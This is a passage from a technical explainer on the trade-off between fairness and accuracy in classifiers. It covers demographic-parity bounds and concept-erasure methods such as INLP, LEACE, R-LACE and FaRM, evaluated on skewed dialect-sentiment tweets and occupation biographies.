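Let b₁ and b₀ be the base rates, meaning the true shares of happy tweets in the two groups, and let r be the share that the classifier labels happy, which parity makes the same in both. Each wrong prediction changes the count of happy labels by only one, so the groups' error rates are at least |b₁ − r| and |b₀ − r|. The distance from b₁ to r plus the distance from r to b₀ cannot be shorter than the direct distance, so

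error₁ + error₀ ≥ |b₁ − b₀|

At skew s, the base rates are s and 1 − s, and they differ by 2s − 1. With two groups of equal size, the overall error rate is half the sum, which gives

accuracy ≤ 1 − (2s − 1)/2 = 1.5 − s

The accuracy ceiling is 100% without skew, 90% at 60% skew, 80% at 70% skew and 70% at 80% skew. It applies to test data with the same skew, even for a classifier given every tweet's true sentiment and dialect.

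Such a perfectly informed classifier could reach the ceiling only by mislabelling tweets it could have classified correctly. At 80% skew, it might label half of each group happy. For every 100 tweets in African-American English, it would have to label 30 of the 80 happy ones sad, and for every 100 in Standard American English, it would have to label 30 of the 80 sad ones happy. It would then recognise 62.5% of the happy tweets in African-American English and all of those in Standard American English. This is a TPR gap of 0.375, so parity on skewed data can work directly against equal opportunity.

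When parity holds only partly, Zhao and Gordon's bound weakens by the size of the parity gap, the difference between the two groups' rates of happy predictions:

error₁ + error₀ ≥ |b₁ − b₀| − parity gap

If the test tweets had the same 80% skew, the adversarially trained classifier must still have labelled the two groups happy at rates at least 13.6 points apart. Its accuracy of 76.8% means an average error of 23.2%, so the two groups' error rates sum to 46.4%. The base rates differ by 60 points, and errors can close at most 46.4 points of that gap.

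Another version of the bound covers representations that still leak. Suppose the best possible attacker predicts race with accuracy a on tweets with skew s. For equal groups, Zhao and Gordon's formula then reduces to

accuracy ≤ 1 − (s − a)

whenever a is below s. At 80% skew, a representation that lets the best attacker reach 55% allows at most 75% accuracy on sentiment, and one that lets it reach 65% allows 85%. A real attacker may fall short of the best one, in which case a ceiling worked out from its score is too strict.

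The accuracy losses from linear projection do not match the ceilings that parity imposes. At 70% skew, the unmodified classifier's accuracy of 81% was one point above the ceiling of 80%, so parity required a loss of only one point, but projection lowered accuracy by 15. At 80% skew, parity required a loss of 14 points, and projection lowered accuracy by 17.

Zhao and Gordon's experiment also shows why the bound predicts accuracy loss poorly. They predicted which adults in 1994 US census data earned at least $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under parity the error rates for the two groups must sum to at least 19.7 points. An ordinary network's error rates already summed to 27.5 points, and an imperfect classifier can move towards parity partly by rearranging mistakes it already makes. Adversarial training cut the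 parity gap from 0.189 to 0.032 and lowered overall accuracy by just 0.9 points. When Zhao and Gordon made the adversary ten times stronger, the gap fell only to 0.028 but the accuracy loss rose to 4.4 points, and most of the extra loss came from the training rather than the base rates.

### Independence within each class

The ceiling follows from requiring predictions to be independent of race across the whole dataset. A classifier can also ignore race in a weaker sense, by treating happy tweets the same regardless of dialect and doing the same for sad tweets.

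A classifier that is right 75% of the time in every combination of dialect and sentiment has 75% accuracy both on balanced tweets and at 80% skew, where it is five points above the parity ceiling. At that skew, 80 of every 100 tweets in African-American English are happy and 20 are sad, and the classifier labels 60 + 5 = 65 of them happy. Of 100 tweets in Standard American English, 20 are happy and 80 are sad, and it labels 15 + 20 = 35 happy. Someone who sees only the predictions and guesses African-American English for every "happy" and Standard American English for every "sad" will be right 65% of the time. The predictions reveal race even though the classifier doesn't use dialect, because they track sentiment, which is correlated with race in this sample.

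Giving both groups 50 happy labels would mean changing 15 of the first group's 65 happy labels to sad, and 15 of the second group's sad labels to happy. About 92% of the labels to be changed were correct, so making the predictions independent of group overall would lower accuracy from 75% to about 62%. No rule that achieves this from the same predictions could do better, even if it knew each tweet's dialect. Requiring independence only within each class would not lower this classifier's accuracy.

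Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result behind this example. They consider data in which the share of positive labels changes within each group, while the inputs for a given group and label keep the same distribution. Skewing the tweets makes exactly this kind of change, provided the experimenter draws at random within each of the four cells. A fixed classifier's true and false positive rates in each group then stay the same, so equalized odds and equal opportunity carry over from one skew to another. Demographic parity depends on the rate of positive predictions, which is

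b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

where b is the group's base rate and FPR is the false positive rate, here the share of sad tweets that the classifier labels happy. This rate moves with b unless TPR and FPR are equal, which would mean that the classifier cannot tell happy from sad.

Going from balanced tweets to 80% skew raises one group's base rate by 30 points and lowers the other's by 30. By Asiaee and Aryan's theorem, no classifier that beats chance in both groups can satisfy parity both before and after such a change. A classifier that is more than 50% accurate also can't satisfy both parity and equalized odds on the skewed tweets. Equalized odds requires the same TPR and FPR in both groups. Since the base rates differ, the groups' prediction rates can then be equal only if TPR equals FPR, which makes accuracy 50%.

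In their simulations, the gap in error rates stayed near 0.03 however far the base rates moved, while the parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also resampled the census income data and restored parity by giving each group its own decision threshold. The separate thresholds lowered accuracy by 0.5 points when the groups' base rates were 20% and 25%, and by 2.5 points when they were 15% and 40%.

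In their tweet experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues aimed for the weaker kind of independence. In each round, they trained the race classifier on tweets of one randomly chosen sentiment, so that it could not use sentiment to predict race. The parity ceiling therefore does not limit their method's accuracy. A better benchmark is the 75% accuracy that the projected classifier achieved on balanced tweets, since a classifier that ignored dialect should keep about that accuracy at every skew. The drop from the original accuracy to 75% is then the accuracy that the dialect shortcut had added, and any drop below 75% is a further loss.

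| Skew | Total cost | Loss of the shortcut | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 70% | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| 80% | 17 | 9 | 8 |

At the two higher skews, about half of the accuracy loss came from the projection and the choice of when to stop, not from anything the fairness aim required. The classifier's predictions also still depended on race within each class, with remaining TPR gaps of 0.24 and 0.15.

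Obliviator, in the version tested here, aims at independence over the whole sample, which is more destructive when sentiment itself predicts race. Suppose that after erasure a classifier has the same accuracy q in every group and class. Its predictions alone then reveal race with accuracy

½ + (s − ½)(2q − 1)

Keeping this figure to 55% limits q to 75% at 60% skew, 62.5% at 70% and 58.3% at 80%. Akbari and colleagues measured 69.6%, 62.8% and 57.8%. If their attackers worked on skewed tweets, the requirement to hide race is enough to explain almost all the loss at the two higher skews. They do not state whether the tweets were skewed or balanced, and the limit would not apply to balanced tweets. They explain the loss by saying that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how strongly the vectors depend on race, which makes it harder to find a solution that preserves sentiment.

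### Why the attacker needs balanced tweets

The correlation between sentiment and race can also distort the measurement of leakage. At 80% skew, an attacker could predict race with 80% accuracy from a representation that contained only the true sentiment. Reducing measured leakage to chance would therefore require removing the information needed to predict sentiment, which is the main task.

Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained and tested their attacker on a balanced set of tweets, even when the classifier had learned from a skewed one. In a balanced set, knowing that a tweet is happy doesn't help identify its author's race, so the attacker has to find some other trace of dialect. This test comes close to measuring whether race is hidden within each class. It can still miss differences that cancel out across the two classes, as in the earlier example of the single-digit representation. Attacking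 the happy and sad tweets separately would catch these.

Measuring privacy requires a different test, because an eavesdropper can use any real association between sentiment and race. If the intercepted messages are skewed, the attacker's data should be skewed in the same way.

### Balanced or skewed test data

As skew increases, an unmodified classifier's accuracy rises from 76% to 84% in Ravfogel and colleagues' DeepMoji experiment but falls from 75.4% to 72.4% in Akbari and colleagues'. Both experiments use the same encoder, corpus and task.

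Different test sets would explain the contradiction. A classifier that has learned to associate African-American English with happiness gains accuracy on happy tweets in that dialect and sad tweets in the other, and loses accuracy on the remaining two kinds. The first two kinds are more common in skewed test data, so the association raises overall accuracy there. On balanced data it doesn't help, and it lowers accuracy when it overrides the tweet's content.

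The published figures allow a check. Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies in the four cells of dialect and sentiment, weighted by their size. Changing the weights from balanced to skew s gives

accuracy on skewed data = accuracy on balanced data + (s − ½) × parity gap

where the parity gap is the one measured on balanced data. Akbari and colleagues report parity gaps of 0.227, 0.311 and 0.375 for the unmodified classifier at 60%, 70% and 80% skew. If their test tweets were balanced, the same classifiers would score 77.8%, 80.4% and 83.6% on skewed tweets. Ravfogel and colleagues report 78%, 81% and 84%.

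Given this match, Ravfogel and colleagues very likely tested on skewed tweets and Akbari and colleagues on balanced ones. Elazar and Goldberg probably used skewed tweets too, since their LSTM gained 12 points from skew. None of the three papers states the mix used to measure sentiment accuracy, so this is an inference from the numbers.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the test set. At 80% skew, Obliviator lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on what appear to be balanced tweets. On skewed tweets, the loss would be between 24 and 28 points. This estimate is a range because the parity gap after erasure, 0.067, is reported without its direction. Linear projection lowered accuracy by 17 points on skewed tweets. The equivalent loss on balanced tweets is about eight points, if the TPR gaps can stand in for the parity gaps, which Ravfogel and colleagues do not report. Obliviator therefore lost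 considerably more accuracy than linear projection on either test set, even though its published loss is slightly smaller. Its task was also harder, because it was meant to hide race from nonlinear attackers.

Removing the dialect shortcut lowers accuracy on a skewed test set but not on a balanced one. Which test set is appropriate depends on where the skew comes from. If race and label are also associated among the people whose texts the classifier will handle, removing the shortcut will cause more errors in use, and whoever decides to ignore race should know how many. If the association is an accident of how the training data was collected, the shortcut will fail in use, and removing it will not reduce accuracy there. The tweets are the second case, because the experimenters created the skew themselves.

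If papers reported the classifier's accuracy for each of the four combinations of author race and label, before and after the intervention, readers could calculate the loss of accuracy for whatever mix they expect in their own data, without needing the original test set.

### The baseline under shifted proportions

If the test population differs from the training population, the unmodified classifier is a doubtful baseline. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, study a simpler case of this problem, in which only the groups' relative sizes change. The base rates within each group stay fixed, unlike in the skewed tweets.

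An unmodified classifier trained on data with few women mostly learns to predict well for men. If the target population is half women, a fairness method may raise accuracy there simply because it gives women more influence on training. Asiaee and Aryan propose first reweighting the training data towards the target population, then comparing the fairness method with the reweighted classifier. When the smaller group is tiny, full reweighting makes the result depend heavily on a handful of people, so Asiaee and Aryan choose weights between the training and target proportions. Holstege and colleagues had worked out such weights in a 2025 ICLR paper, but did not apply them to fairness.

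Asiaee and Aryan trained classifiers on the census income data, with women making up 10% of the training set and 50% of the test set. Reweighting raised accuracy only from 82.8% to 83.1%. Adding a demographic parity penalty to the reweighted classifier lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, to 78.5%.

In a more extreme test, with 1,000 training examples of which 5% were women, the parity penalty appeared to improve accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%. But the reweighted baseline scored 77.5%, so the penalty was 1.3 points less accurate than reweighting. This result is hard to reconcile with another in the same paper, where an unweighted classifier reached 82.3% with the same number of training examples and only 1% women. The argument about baselines does not depend on this result, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

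The argument also applies to the tweets, with weights for each combination of dialect and sentiment instead of each group. Before any erasure, Akbari and colleagues' classifier scored 75.4% when trained on balanced tweets and 72.4% when trained at 80% skew. If both figures come from balanced test tweets, the skewed training had already lowered accuracy by three points, and an intervention that removed only the dialect shortcut could raise accuracy by recovering them. The loss after Obliviator at 80% skew is 14.6 points measured from 72.4%, but 17.6 points measured from 75.4%.

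## Predicting occupation from biographies: removing gender by linear projection

The Bias in Bios collection of biographies has become the usual test for linear projection. Gender and occupation are already correlated in this data, since most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, whereas the experimenters chose how strongly race and sentiment were correlated in the skewed tweets.

### Iterative nullspace projection

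Ravfogel and colleagues call their method iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It starts with an ordinary linear classifier that predicts gender from the vectors. If w is the list of its weights, scaled to length 1, and w·x is the weighted sum for a vector x, subtracting each vector's component along w gives

Px = x − (w·x)w, or in matrix form P = I − wwᵀ

Every projected vector has a weighted sum of zero, so this classifier now makes the same prediction for every biography. The vectors with a weighted sum of zero form the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name.

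Suppose each biography is a vector of just two numbers. The average for women is (2, 1), the average for men is (1, −2), and the gender classifier has weights (0.6, 0.8). The two averages score 2 and −1. Projection turns them into

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

(1, −2) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

Both points now lie on one line through the origin, at right angles to w, and both score zero. But they are at different places on that line, so a new classifier can still partly separate the groups. INLP trains another classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until gender classifiers do no better than guessing the majority gender. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so with two genders, n rounds remove n dimensions. In this example, a second round would move every biography to the origin and destroy all the information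 about occupation as well.

Ravfogel and colleagues last retrain the occupation classifier on the projected vectors, keeping the encoder frozen. This recovers some of the accuracy lost in the projection, since the classifier had learned its weights on the original vectors.

For the biographies, as for the skewed tweets, they trained each round's classifier on examples from a single randomly chosen class, here an occupation. The classifier therefore could not use signs that someone was a nurse as evidence that the person was a woman.

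### The 2020 results

Ravfogel and colleagues tried three representations of each biography: counts of each vocabulary word, the sum of pretrained FastText word vectors, and the summary vector from BERT's final layer. They did not adapt FastText or BERT to the task, and they used a linear occupation classifier in all three cases.

| | Word counts | Word vectors | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender classifiers used | 100 | 150 | 300 |
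| Accuracy before | 78.2 | 78.1 | 80.9 |
| Accuracy after | 80.1 | 73.0 | 75.2 |
| TPR gap before | 0.203 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| TPR gap after | 0.124 | 0.089 | 0.095 |

The TPR gap fell by 39% with word counts, 52% with word vectors and 48% with BERT. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points with word counts but fell by more than five points with word vectors and with BERT. The test set has 98,344 biographies, far too many for sampling error to explain changes of this size. The results don't report how accurately an attacker could recover gender from the biographies after the projection, so we can't tell how much gender information remained.

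### Deleting names and pronouns instead

A much simpler intervention is to delete first names, pronouns and titles from the text, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with a list of eleven words besides the names. When texts are represented as word counts, this is a kind of projection, because deleting "she" everywhere sets one number in every vector to zero. INLP found many of the same words without a list. The four words whose weights it changed most, averaged over the occupations, were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her". The ranking also included "specializes", "english" and the comma further down, which Ravfogel and colleagues thought might be accidents of the data.

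Ravfogel and colleagues compare the two approaches by the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women. With word vectors, the correlation was 0.896 on the original text, 0.71 after De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the gendered words, and 0.425 after INLP, which worked on text that still contained them. The correlation would stay the same if a method halved the gap in every occupation, so these figures don't show how large the gaps were after the deletion. Ravfogel and colleagues also don't compare how much accuracy each approach loses, which someone choosing between deleting a short list of words and training 150 classifiers would want to know.

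### The gain with word counts

Projection only takes information away, so a rise in accuracy is odd. It is odder still because the occupation classifier is linear. If W′ stands for its weights after retraining, then

W′(Px) = (W′P)x

A classifier with weights W′P would therefore have given the same scores on the original vectors as W′ gives on the projected ones. The unprojected model could have made all of the better predictions, but training did not find those weights.

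Ravfogel and colleagues report the gain without explaining it. The original word-count classifier may have overfitted. It has a separate weight for each word in each of 28 occupations, and projection may have removed some weights that fitted chance patterns in the training set. The optimiser may also have stopped early. Very common words dominate raw counts and can slow training, and several of them are among the most-changed words. Removing gender is a less likely cause, because gender helps predict occupation in both the training and the test biographies. Retraining the original classifier with other settings, or removing 100 random directions, would help decide between these explanations.

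Ravfogel and colleagues met a similar puzzle with GloVe word vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, the vectors agreed better with human judgements of how similar two words are, and the correlation on one standard test rose from 0.373 to 0.489. They call this surprising and suggest that many words carry a gender component that people ignore when judging similarity. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, later removed gender from GloVe using far fewer directions, and the same correlation rose only from 0.37 to 0.39. If gender had been lowering the correlation, their vectors should have improved as much, so INLP's larger gain probably came from removing something other than gender.

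### Removing gender or removing dimensions

BERT's vector has 768 numbers, and 300 gender classifiers remove up to 300 dimensions, or 39% of them. FastText vectors usually have 300 numbers, so 150 classifiers would remove up to half. Some of the five-point losses in accuracy may therefore have nothing to do with gender. Removing the same number of random directions and retraining the occupation classifier would test this, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not do so on the biographies. On GloVe, they compared removing ten learned directions with removing ten chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man". A linear classifier then predicted gender with 54.4% accuracy after they removed the learned directions and 80.7% after they removed the hand-chosen ones. This shows that INLP picks good directions for hiding gender, but not how much removing them lowers occupation accuracy.

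The nearest thing to the missing control comes from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. Their method, R-LACE, turns the search for a projection into a game:

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(z, θᵀPx)

R-LACE trains a linear gender classifier θ to minimise its loss, while choosing a projection P that maximises that loss by removing at most k directions. This resembles adversarial training, except that the encoder stays fixed and its output can be changed only by a projection. Projections do not form a smooth set that an optimiser can move through, so R-LACE also allows weighted averages of them during training.

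The table shows the results for BERT without fine-tuning. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Directions removed | Occupation accuracy | Gender accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.14 | 99.32 | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 79.09 | 98.98 | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 71.94 | 53.21 | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 78.86 | 52.48 | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 77.28 | 52.77 | 0.102 |

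INLP lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while R-LACE reduced the gender classifier to chance with a loss of 0.28 points. Hiding gender from linear classifiers therefore accounts for very little of INLP's loss. Removing 100 directions with R-LACE instead of one lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points, so the number of dimensions does not account for most of the loss either. The remaining 5.3 points depend on which 100 directions INLP removed. Its classifiers use anything correlated with gender, which in these biographies includes a great deal of information about occupation. After 100 directions, the TPR gaps are almost the same for both methods, so INLP's extra loss brought no visible gain in fairness.

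The comparison is limited because R-LACE did not pick its other 99 directions at random. The experimenters also first compressed the vectors to 300 numbers, so 100 directions were a third of the space. The split may differ for the 5.7 points that INLP lost on full BERT vectors in 2020.

After fine-tuning on the occupation task, BERT had an accuracy of 85.12%, and removing 100 directions lowered it only to 84.98% with INLP and 85.04% with R-LACE. Accuracy at predicting gender fell from 96.9% to between 53% and 54.3%. A network trained for the task seems to store occupation in a form that survives the loss of many directions. But the TPR gap barely changed, falling from 0.123 to 0.113 with INLP and 0.115 with R-LACE, with a spread between runs of about 0.01. In the same experiment, new attackers recovered gender more than 99% of the time from each of two versions of BERT trained with gradient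 reversal.

### Moving the averages together

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved a result that explains why one direction can be enough. A representation is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average vector. The reason is that a linear score, averaged over a group, equals the score of the group's average vector. If the averages coincide, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function such as cross-entropy. (This definition uses loss rather than accuracy. If one group's scores are lopsided, a well-placed threshold may still do slightly better than chance.)

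In the two-number example, the group averages (2, 1) and (1, −2) differ by (1, 3), but INLP removed the direction (0.6, 0.8). These directions differ because a classifier's weights also depend on how noisy each number is. If the two numbers vary independently within each group and follow bell curves with standard deviations of 2 and 3, the best weights are proportional to 1/4 and 3/9, which gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing the direction (1, 3) instead moves both averages to (1.5, −0.5) in a single step.

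Spectral attribute removal (SAL), the method of Shao and colleagues, computes the covariance between each number in the vector and each value of the attribute. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that vary most with the attribute, and projects them out. A linear classifier had predicted gender perfectly from GloVe vectors. Removing the first direction did not change accuracy, but removing two lowered it to 50.2%.

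LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also removes the difference between the averages, but it moves each vector by the smallest amount possible on average. For two groups the edit is

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·d)] d

where d is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and w is the direction of the best least-squares gender classifier. Each biography slides along d by an amount that depends on its gender score. With equal groups in the example above, the average squared distance moved is 10.5, compared with 11.0 for a projection at right angles to d. The saving grows when the numbers in a vector are strongly correlated or have very different spreads.

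On the biographies, LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the TPR gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the earlier reduction. The accuracy loss, 2.0 points without refitting or 1.2 points with it, describes LEACE fairly only when reported with the corresponding TPR gap.

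Belrose and colleagues ran a random-direction control on a different task. They erased information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from every layer of several language models without retraining them. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, but stayed at 0.69 when they removed the same number of random directions. Removing that many directions did not by itself raise the loss, but the number was small. In a related test on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still had not fully hidden the parts of speech.

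### Keeping the information the task needs

LEACE makes a small edit to the vectors without taking the main task into account. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which equalises the group averages while keeping the covariance between the vectors and the main-task label exactly the same. SPLICE changes the vectors as little as these two conditions allow.

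They also proved that the choice between SAL, LEACE and SPLICE often makes no difference to a classifier's predictions. All three collapse the same direction, so biographies that differ only along it become identical under each method. The methods put the resulting points in different places, but a linear classifier retrained without regularisation can adjust its weights to compensate, and so makes the same predictions with all three. Such a classifier therefore loses as much accuracy on a given set of biographies with SAL or SPLICE as it does with LEACE.

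The choice matters when nobody retrains the last layer, or when training includes regularisation, a penalty on large weights. If an edit shrinks the useful part of the vector, the classifier needs large weights to use it, and the penalty discourages them. Holstege and colleagues tested this by using a fine-tuned BERT to separate professors from other people. They varied how strongly being a professor was correlated with being male in the training data, and tested on biographies with no such correlation. As the correlation grew stronger, SPLICE kept more accuracy than LEACE or SAL, both overall and for whichever combination of gender and occupation had the lowest accuracy.

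Whichever projection is used, hiding gender overall conflicts with hiding it within each occupation. Suppose a collection contains only nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. Suppose also that men and women have the same average vector within each occupation, n for nurses and s for surgeons. The overall average is then 0.8n + 0.2s for women and 0.2n + 0.8s for men, a difference of 0.6(n − s). Making the overall averages equal would require n = s, and then no linear classifier could tell nurses from surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any two-valued label and attribute that are associated. With 28 occupations the conflict is milder, because only one weighted combination of the occupation averages has to be zero.

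He and colleagues built a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each class instead of overall, as INLP's single-occupation classifiers are meant to do. They tested it on images, including chest X-rays where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube. The new version recovered most of the performance that ordinary LEACE had lost, and leakage within each diagnosis did not exceed a margin they had set in advance. Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the biographies.

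### Erasing attributes without labels

All these methods require a gender label for each person, at least in the training data. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labels with text that people wrote about themselves. The data come from four communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The classifier takes a question's title and an answer, and predicts whether the answer's score reached a set threshold, used as a proxy for helpfulness. Half the answers are labeled helpful, so chance accuracy is 50%. No user appears in both the training and the test set.

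Their method, H-SAL, works like SAL but measures how the answer vectors vary with vectors of the users' "About Me" texts. A profile contains many kinds of information, so there are many directions to remove, and the main experiments removed 50. SAL, which had the attribute labels, removed only about as many directions as the attribute has groups. The study also tested the removal of 50 random directions, a control missing from the INLP experiments. Each cell below gives accuracy and then the TPR gap in percentage points, averaged over BERT and two larger language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

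| Community, attribute | No erasure | 50 random directions | SAL | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, reputation | 69.2 / 8.6 | 68.8 / 7.7 | 68.4 / 0.2 | 67.5 / 0.3 |
| Mathematics, country | 61.0 / 9.7 | 60.9 / 9.3 | 60.9 / 7.1 | 57.1 / 4.2 |
| English, engagement | 63.6 / 9.6 | 63.0 / 7.6 | 62.2 / 3.6 | 61.7 / 6.5 |
| Super User, gender | 58.8 / 11.6 | 57.2 / 10.7 | 59.1 / 11.6 | 58.1 / 10.4 |

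Reputation is the site's score for a user's past contributions, and engagement measures how active the user has been. On Stack Overflow, profile texts closed the reputation gap almost as well as reputation labels did. They did better than country labels in the Mathematics community and worse than engagement labels in the English one. The gender results are the weakest, partly because Shao and colleagues inferred gender from first names. The Super User test set also has only 188 entries for each gender, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

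Over all 20 pairings of a community with an attribute, removing random directions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, SAL by 0.6 and H-SAL by 1.8. Removing 50 directions using profile text therefore lowered accuracy by 1.2 points more than using the labels. Removing 50 random directions would account for about a quarter of H-SAL's loss. With only five directions removed, the average loss was 1.0 point for H-SAL and 0.1 for random directions, so most of the extra loss from the other 45 directions comes from the information they contain. Profiles mention expertise, which presumably helps to predict whether an answer is useful.

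These accuracy losses are more significant than they look because the original classifiers were not far above chance. For country in the Mathematics community, H-SAL lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, more than a third of the original classifier's 11-point margin over chance.

### What linear protection leaves open

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether nonlinear classifiers could recover gender from GloVe word vectors after INLP. A linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with only 49.3% accuracy, but a network with one hidden layer reached 85.0%. A nonlinear support vector machine did no better than chance.

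R-LACE left more nonlinear traces of gender than INLP did. In the 2022 experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues found that both kinds of nonlinear attacker could still predict gender from GloVe vectors with more than 90% accuracy after R-LACE's projection. INLP removes many more directions, which may have eliminated some nonlinear traces of gender along with the useful information, though the two experiments differ in other ways. R-LACE's loss of 0.28 points on the biographies therefore reflects hiding gender only from linear classifiers.

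## Predicting occupation from biographies: removing gender against any attacker

A linear attacker fails once men and women have the same average vector, but a nonlinear attacker can use any other difference between the groups. For example, women's vectors may be more spread out than men's, or one group may have few vectors in a region where the other has many. Erasure defeats every attacker only if the erased vectors have the same distribution in both groups, meaning they are statistically independent of gender.

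Linear projection leaves gender easy to recover from the biographies. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi trained a small neural network to predict gender from BERT vectors after INLP had projected gender out of them. The network was 94.9% accurate, compared with 99.6% before the projection and 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender.

LEACE equalises the averages with a single formula. Nobody has found such a formula for equalising whole distributions, so the methods below all look for an approximate solution by training.

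### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

Training requires a measure of how strongly the vectors depend on gender. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) provides one without training an attacker.

Ordinary covariance between gender and one of the numbers in the vector detects only a difference in averages. HSIC looks at functions of the vector instead. Take a smooth function f of the vector x and a smooth function g of the attribute z, and calculate their covariance:

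cov(f, g) = E[(f(x) − E f(x)) × (g(z) − E g(z))]

If x and z are independent, the covariance is zero for every choice of f and g. If they are dependent, some pair of functions gives a different result. HSIC takes the pair with the largest covariance σ₁, then the best pair at right angles to it, and so on, and adds up the squares:

HSIC = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

The functions must be smooth because a sufficiently jagged f could fit accidents in any finite sample and make independent variables look related.

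In practice nobody has to search for the functions. A kernel, which scores how similar two vectors are, does the work. The Gaussian kernel gives identical vectors a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. For n biographies, the estimate is

HSIC ≈ (1/n²) × trace(K H L H)

K holds the similarity between every pair of vectors. L holds a 1 for every pair of people of the same gender and a 0 for every other pair, and H subtracts the averages. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true HSIC is zero only when the two variables are independent.

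A tiny example shows what the kernel adds. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with two men at 0 and two women at −1 and 1. Both groups average 0, so a linear kernel gives an HSIC of exactly zero. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), the average similarity is 1 among the men, 0.51 among the women (counting each person's similarity to herself) and 0.37 between a man and a woman. Then

1 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77

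and HSIC is one-eighth of this, about 0.10. The kernel has detected that the women are further from the centre.

The 0.77 is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). When an attribute has two values with shares p and 1 − p, HSIC is the squared MMD multiplied by 2p²(1 − p)². For gender, minimising one therefore also minimises the other, and methods based on either quantity differ in how they change the vectors and what else they are designed to preserve.

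A low estimate of dependence does not prove independence, because the estimate varies with the kernel's width. A wide kernel misses fine differences, and a narrow one picks up chance patterns. Experimenters therefore still test the erased vectors by trying to predict gender from them.

### FaRM, KRaM and LEOPARD

FaRM, the method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, measures how spread out a set of vectors is by the number of bits needed to record each one to within a precision ε:

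R(V) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) VVᵀ)

V holds the n vectors and d is their length. Tightly clustered vectors take few bits to encode. On the biographies, FaRM trained a four-layer network to maximise the bits needed to encode the vectors within each gender plus the bits needed to encode all the vectors together. This pushes the vectors of people of the same gender apart until the two groups overlap.

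For BERT vectors, the attacker's accuracy on gender fell from 99.6% to 55.6%, but occupation accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 55.8%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi suggest that occupation accuracy fell 25 points because gender and occupation are highly correlated in this dataset. They also found that a shallower network or shorter training preserved much more information about occupation but left a lot of information about gender.

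*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) introduced a variant called KRaM that holds the total spread of the vectors roughly constant. If the whole space expands, a curved boundary can still separate the groups, but if it shrinks, all the texts become alike and the vectors are no longer useful. On balanced tweets, KRaM lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.5% to 72.4% and race accuracy from 87.7% to 54.0%.

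LEOPARD, the method of Saillenfest and Lemberger, returns to projection. It keeps only r dimensions of the vector, chosen to minimise the MMD between the projected groups. A smaller r removes more information. The stronger version first applies LEACE to equalise the groups' averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger also re-ran FaRM and KRaM on the same vectors and tested them with the same attackers. The table shows accuracy in percent, with BERT vectors for the biographies and DeepMoji vectors for the tweets. Chance accuracy is 53.5% for gender and 50% for race.

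| Method | Occupation | Gender | Sentiment | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 99.4 | 75.8 | 88.0 |
| FaRM | 55.6 | 58.8 | 73.9 | 53.7 |
| KRaM | 51.4 | 56.4 | 73.9 | 53.7 |
| LEOPARD, r = 150 | 65.5 | 55.9 | – | – |
| LEOPARD, r = 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 | – | – |
| LEOPARD, r = 15 | – | – | 70.2 | 57.2 |

On the biographies, LEOPARD with 150 dimensions predicted occupation ten points more accurately than FaRM and left less gender information for an attacker to recover. Reducing the dimensions from 150 to 50 lowered the attacker's accuracy by only 1.8 points but lowered occupation accuracy by 11.4.

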